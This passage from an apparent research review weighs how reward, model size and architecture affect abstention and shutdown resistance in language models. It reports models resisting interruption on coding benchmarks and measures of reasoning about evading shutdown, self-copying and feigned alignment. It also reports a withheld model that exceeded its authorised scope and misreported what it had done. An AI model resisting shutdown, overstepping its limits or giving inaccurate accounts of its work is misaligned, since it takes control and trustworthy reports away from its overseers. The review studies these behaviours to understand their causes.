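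The models may also have recognised the tests. Other language models, acting as judges, put the average probability that a transcript came from an evaluation at 95% or more for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They put it at 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% they gave transcripts from real use. Failures were no more common on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench, so there is no sign that models resist more when a test looks realistic, though the two collections also differ in many other ways.

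### Training for reward as the suspected cause

Palisade Research explains the resistance in *Help keep AI under human control*, where it reports that current training methods seem to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. It had predicted that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning would pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier models. The prediction is plausible, because rewarding finished tasks strengthens whatever behaviour gets them finished, including pushing past obstacles. But Palisade concedes that behavioural research mostly proves that a model can act in some way under some conditions, and shows less about when and why it does.

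The differences between models are poor evidence for this explanation. Recent models from different companies have all had extensive training for reward, yet their rates on the same Terminal-Bench requests range from 0 to 11.7%. Their developers may also have trained them to accept interruption, to different degrees and by unpublished methods.

Yufei He and colleagues addressed the question directly in 2025 with a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. It consists of 76 written scenarios about behaviour that would help with almost any goal: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. They used it to compare models trained mainly by direct reinforcement learning with models trained by RLHF. Any gap in such a comparison has at least four other possible causes:

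- The models differ in size, and a larger model may be better at seeing how avoiding shutdown would help.
- They learned from different data, which may include different amounts of writing about AI systems that resist their makers.
- They may respond differently to the same prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scenarios to measure how far a short addition to the prompt can raise or lower the rate.
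- They come from different developers, whose safety training also differs.

#### One model at sixteen points in its training

Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids differences in size and developer. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran InstrumentalEval on 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released reasoning model. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons between answers, and finally applied RLVR. A language model judged whether each response contained the kind of reasoning the scenario was meant to detect.

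| Checkpoint | Scenarios with such reasoning (of 76) | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0 |
| After DPO, before RLVR | 29 | 38.2 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4 |
| RLVR, final model | 9 | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues emphasise that the rate rises early in RLVR and then falls below its level after imitation. Most of the early increase, however, happened during DPO, before RLVR began. RLVR raised the count only from 29 scenarios to 35, at step 200, which is the highest of 13 intermediate checkpoints that fluctuate a good deal. By the end, RLVR had cut the rate by more than two thirds from its level after DPO. In a preliminary test of the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training.

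A simple version of Palisade's explanation would predict the opposite, but the measurement has several problems. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, little better than chance, and on 88% at the end. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.30 after imitation to 0.22, so the size of the drop depends partly on the cut-off for counting a response. The study also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so if RLVR taught the model to reason at greater length, the judge may have seen fewer of its conclusions. A model that writes less about avoiding shutdown may also be no less likely to avoid it when it has tools and a task to finish.

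Even a sound measurement would not show that the reward caused the fall, because the data changed along with the kind of training and no comparison run used a different reward. RLVR rewards do not normally depend on how a model responds to shutdown, so the change would be a side effect, like the weakening of a hedge in situations that never arise in training.

#### A model that OpenAI did not release

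Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that two later models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often omitted known obstacles when describing their work.

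### An experiment that could identify the cause

To show that the reward causes a model to resist shutdown, researchers would have to vary the reward and hold everything else fixed. They could train several copies of one model from the same checkpoint, on the same tasks, for the same number of steps and with the same KL penalty. Partway through some episodes, three of the copies would receive a verified order to stop.

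| Copy | Orders to stop in training | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Finishing the task |
| 2 | None | Chance, with the same average as copy 1 |
| 3 | In some episodes | Finishing the task, even after an order |
| 4 | In the same episodes | Finishing or stopping equally, after an order |
| 5 | In the same episodes | Only stopping, after an order |

Comparing copies 1 and 2 tests Palisade's explanation. If an ordinary task reward makes models harder to interrupt, copy 1 should resist more than copy 2, which has had just as much training but no reason to finish anything. Copies 3, 4 and 5 get the same tasks and orders, so a consistent difference between them must come from the reward and what it leads each copy to do. The earlier calculations imply that copy 3 should resist most and copy 5 least. They give no prediction for copy 4, because its rewards tie.

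The final test should use new kinds of task and a shutdown order that the model can verify and that clearly takes precedence. It should also include orders that arrive after the task is done, as the DeepMind team's test did, to help show whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or to keep running. Copy 2 would probably be worse at the tasks, so researchers should also compare the copies on tasks that all of them can complete. Each copy would need several training runs, since reward hacking led to wider misalignment in only some of the AI Security Institute's runs. Researchers would also need many trials, because the rates in recent tests were low and telling a rate of 1% from one of 3% takes nearly 800 independent trials per copy.

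Two studies cover parts of this experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues showed that rewarding corrigible answers makes them more common, and DReST fine-tuning made two small models less likely to give something up to avoid shutdown. Neither study included matching copies trained with more reward for resisting a genuine order to stop.

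## Objective, architecture and scale compared

The proposed experiment with five copies varies the reward within a single model. To compare the effect of the reward with that of size or architecture, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models of different sizes and architectures, changing one factor at a time. Two models of different sizes, for instance, should be trained on the same text, given the same later training and evaluated with the same test.

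The test should also measure what a model does by default separately from what it can do. One way is to ask the same questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to abstain when information is missing. If a larger model does better than a smaller one only with the instruction, size has improved its ability to abstain but not its default behaviour.

Even a well-controlled comparison can't rank objective, architecture and scale in general, because they have no common unit. For example, nobody can say how much larger a network would have to be for that change to be as big as adding a 1-point penalty for wrong answers. A finding that training matters more than size therefore holds only for the sizes and training methods compared.

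### What comparisons of released models mix together

Much of the published evidence compares models that companies have already released. The larger models often differ from the smaller ones in developer, data and later training, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) illustrates the problem with requests for code that no model could honestly write, either because the task is theoretically impossible or because it involves a plausible but non-existent software package or similar item. On the theoretically impossible tasks, models in the smallest size group made something up 84% of the time and those in the largest group 32%. But the gap was much smaller between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On the same tasks, the larger one made something up 26% of the time and the smaller one 30%, and over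 all the requests both had a rate of 46%.

Error rates also mix knowledge with restraint. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and abstains on a share a of the rest. Its share of wrong answers is then

(1 − k)(1 − a).

With k = 0.4 and a = 0.1, the model is wrong on 54% of questions. A larger model with k = 0.8 and the same a is wrong on 18%, although it is no more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

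Greater knowledge may explain some of the strongest evidence that larger models are more careful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), one hallucination measure was 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.91% for larger proprietary ones. That measure mostly reflects whether a model recognises the subject of the question. Errors about its details fell much less. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that accuracy rises with size among openly released models, but hallucination rates do not consistently fall.

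### Size within a family

AbstentionBench largely avoids the problem of knowledge by testing models on questions they should not answer directly, however much they know. Its 20 datasets cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. Kirichenko and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of such questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Average recall barely changed over a fifty-fold increase in size, from 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

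Other families show more improvement. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about videos filmed inside homes. A user might ask whether the bathroom floor is wet when the camera never entered the bathroom. The benchmark pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions like this with 1,636 answerable ones. Recall for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models was 24% at 2 billion parameters, 28% at 4 billion, 34% at 8 billion and 31% at 32 billion.

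Model size predicted abstention poorly across families. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 27% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-5 on 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of any model, 43%, compared with 91% for people. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to training objectives and to how the models connect images with text, but they did not experimentally vary either factor across families.

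The gains from size are clearest on problems whose flaws are hard to spot. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, abstention on unsolvable competition problems rose from 21% to 37% between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of one model, and from 47% to 54% between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of another. The prompt included the option to say "I don't know", so the gain may reflect what the models can do when given that option more than what they do by default. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models in a family generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, as measured by the margin between answering and abstaining.

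Studies disagree on whether larger models within a family hallucinate less. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, found that they do in both the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 series. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found the same for Llama and Qwen, but the larger Gemma model hallucinated more than the smaller one, and the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly. Both studies measure errors, so here too larger models could improve because they know more.

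More reasoning per answer is another kind of scale, and it often made models abstain less. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the reasoning model s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on maths and science questions rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a recall of 22%, against 31% for the ordinary version.

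### Training at a fixed size

The Tülu 3 models allow a fuller comparison because Kirichenko and colleagues tested two sizes after every stage of training. Both sizes start from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, which Meta also trained into assistants with a different recipe.

| Training so far | Recall at 8 billion (%) | Recall at 70 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44 | 49 |
| Tülu: imitation | 43 | 57 |
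| Tülu: preference comparisons | 53 | 67 |
| Tülu: RLVR | 51 | 66 |
| Meta's own later training | 66 | 64 |

The larger model scores 15 points higher on abstention than the smaller one after the full Tülu recipe, but 2 points lower after Meta's. Switching recipes changes the score by 15 points at the smaller size and 2 at the larger. The claim that size has almost no effect on abstention therefore holds for Meta's finished models but not for the Tülu ones, although both series started from the same pretrained networks.

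RLVR lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points, which could be chance because each figure comes from a single training run. The largest losses came from training models to reason at length. Recall fell from 66% to 46% when DeepSeek's developers trained a Llama model this way, and from 71% to 43% when a Qwen model was trained to become s1.1. Both models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers caused the losses, but such rewards could have done so only indirectly, through the stronger model.

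#### One reward, several starting points

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied both model size and training. In one recipe, they showed a model two worked solutions to the same maths problem and trained it to imitate a stronger model's verdict on which was more trustworthy. After 70,352 of these comparisons, the model was trained to imitate 9,484 maths solutions and then went through reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. The other recipes included the same maths reward but differed in the training before or after it.

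They tested the models on AbstentionBench and reported the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where R is recall and P is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate. The scores below, out of 100, come from Qwen3 models whose prompt did not mention abstaining.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths imitation, then maths reward | 58.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
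| Same, with a preference stage before the reward | 56.6 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| Short maths imitation, maths reward, then reinforcement learning for abstention | 62.3 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| Long maths imitation, then maths reward | 67.0 | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Comparisons, short maths imitation, then maths reward | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.4 |

Over the recipes and sizes in the table, training affected the scores more than size did. In four of the five rows, scores at different sizes differ by no more than about 3 points, and in the row with the preference stage they differ by up to 7. Scores differ across recipes by 10 points at the smallest size, 8 at the middle one and 6 at the largest.

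Adding the comparisons to the short maths recipe raised its score by 5 to 6 points. Part of that gain may come simply from more training. The fourth recipe uses the same number of examples, all ordinary answerable maths problems, and the recipe with comparisons scores 2.5 points lower than it at 4 billion parameters, 0.5 higher at 8 billion and 2 higher at 14 billion. The comparisons also changed the model that reinforcement learning started from, without changing the reward. The only row that adds a reward for abstaining scored about 2 to 4 points higher than the first.

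Adding an instruction to abstain when appropriate raised the first recipe's score by 14 points at 4 billion parameters, 10 at 8 billion and 4 at 14 billion. At the two smaller sizes, the instruction raised the score more than any change in training did, which suggests that the models could already abstain more often than they did. With the instruction, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.7, compared with 70.2 before any of this training. Maths training may have made abstention harder to elicit, although a different instruction might have worked better.

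The maths reward did less damage to larger models. It lowered the first recipe's score by 2.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.6 at 8 billion and 1.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 14.9 points, but it belongs to a different family, so size can't be the whole explanation.

#### Abstention without the evidence

Training can also raise abstention without teaching a model when to abstain. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on their household questions, and recall rose from 27% to 83%, a far bigger change than increasing model size produced. But recall also reached 83% when they trained a copy with random images, and 86% with no images. A simple classifier using only word counts from the question reached 85%. The model had learned which wordings tend to mark an unanswerable question, and it gave the same response to a question whatever the video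 showed.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning that rewards both abstaining and explaining what is missing. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat much larger models without this training.

### Memory and random choice

Some architectures can't represent certain hedging policies, whatever the reward. For example, the slot-machine player that can't remember the result of its trial can't use that result to choose its next move. Adding memory makes the better policy representable but doesn't ensure that training selects it. Rahme's agents with memory did no better than ordinary ones in new game levels.

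Language models also have trouble choosing at random, which can look like another limit of this kind. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If the patrol chooses evenly, an attack on any one server succeeds 75% of the time. Three Gemini models chose so unevenly over 1,024 separate requests that an attacker who knew how often they chose each server would succeed 97 to 99.9% of the time.

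The architecture allows an even choice. A separate program draws each token at random from the network's probabilities, so the network can pick evenly among ten digits by making them equally likely. Gu and colleagues read these probabilities from two pretrained models, and every digit had between 5% and 14%. In the reasoning models built from them, the most likely digit had 66% in one model and 69% in the other. The later training seems to have removed most of the randomness, although this comparison can't show which stage did so. The architecture would prevent an even choice only in a system that always outputs the most likely token, because that system would give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

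Larger models were no better at choosing randomly on their own, but size did help when the prompt supplied a random number and the model only had to convert it. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could turn that number into an evenly distributed digit, and those with at least 8 billion could turn it into a draw from a bell curve. A suitable objective can also restore even choice directly, as when DReST fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B split its choices almost equally between short and long runs.

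One result hints that architecture affects hallucination more broadly. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Larger models generally made this error less often. Mamba-Codestral, the only model tested that was not a transformer (the standard design for language models), made it less often than every other model of similar size. One model is too little evidence to credit the design, because its training could also explain the result.

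### Size, training and shutdown

The evidence about corrigibility is thinner. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early attempt to vary model size and training together. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of RLHF, using questions that language models had helped to write. More RLHF made the models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown, and larger models expressed more interest in acquiring resources and preserving their goals.

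That study has a controlled design, which most later studies lack, but it recorded only what models said they wanted and did not test whether they would accept or resist shutdown. Its models are also several generations old, and developers have since changed what they reward. The result shows that reward from human preferences can move such statements in an unwelcome direction, but it provides little evidence about current models.

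Alparslan and colleagues' results for OLMo-3 checkpoints suggest that size and training have separate effects. The 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about evading shutdown or similar behaviour in eight more of the 76 scenarios than the 7-billion-parameter model, both after imitation training and at the end of training. The stages between those two points reduced each model's count by ten. The measurement has weaknesses, so this pattern may not hold.

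The evidence about corrigibility is strongest for the effect of the reward, because Hudson and Cullen and colleagues changed the reward while holding the model fixed. None of the shutdown experiments described so far varied the architecture.

### The studies side by side

Each row below gives the effect of one factor. The measures differ, so the sizes of the effects are comparable only within a study.

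| Behaviour | Factor varied | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedging** | | | |
| Abstention | Size, 8 to 405 billion, Meta's training | Kirichenko and colleagues | Recall 66% to 68% |
| Abstention | Size, 8 to 70 billion, Tülu training | Kirichenko and colleagues | Recall 51% to 66% |
| Abstention | Adding RLVR | Kirichenko and colleagues | Recall down 1 to 2 points |
| Abstention | Size, 4 to 14 billion | Li and colleagues | F1 differs by 2 to 7 points |
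| Abstention | Training recipe | Li and colleagues | F1 differs by 6 to 10 points |
| Abstention on videos | Size, 2 to 32 billion | Wu and colleagues | Recall 24% to 31% |
| Abstention on videos | Fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues | Recall 27% to 83%, mostly from wording |
| Random choice of a digit | All later training | Gu and colleagues | Likeliest digit from 14% to 66–69% |
| Trying an unknown slot machine | Memory | Worked example | Best score from 5 to 6.7 |
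| **Corrigibility** | | | |
| Stated wish to avoid shutdown | Amount of RLHF | Perez and colleagues | Stronger wish |
| Reasoning about evading shutdown and similar acts | Size, 7 to 32 billion | Alparslan and colleagues | 8 more scenarios of 76 |
| Reasoning about evading shutdown and similar acts | DPO and RLVR together | Alparslan and colleagues | 10 fewer scenarios of 76 |
| Influencing an overseer to get a longer run | Reward | Cullen and colleagues | 91 to 47 prompts of 100 |
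| Accepting shutdown in a grid | Reward | Hudson | 6% to 89% of agents |

### Why size can push either way

The disagreements about size are what one would expect if it changes which policies a model can represent or learn, while the objective determines which of them pays. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 0.1 chance on the other half. A small model can't tell the two halves apart, and a large one can. Both earn 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and lose λ points for a wrong answer. The policy with the highest average reward then abstains on the following share of questions:

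| Penalty λ for a wrong answer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

With no penalty, both models always guess. With a penalty of 0.5, the small model gains 0.175 points per question by answering everything, so it never abstains, while the large one does better by skipping the hard half. With a penalty of 1, the small model would lose 0.1 points per question by answering everything, so it always abstains, while the large one still answers the easy half. The large model therefore abstains as often as the small one with no penalty, more often with a penalty of 0.5, and less often with a penalty of 1.

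Jha and colleagues trained two models under the rule in the last row. The weaker one abstained far more often, which fits this pattern, but the models also came from different families.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. In the earlier example where the reward counted harm in only half of the training episodes, always accepting shutdown was the best policy only for an agent that couldn't tell the two kinds of episode apart. If greater size lets an agent tell them apart, a developer could train a small model that accepts every order to stop, then train a larger one with the same objective that refuses half of them.
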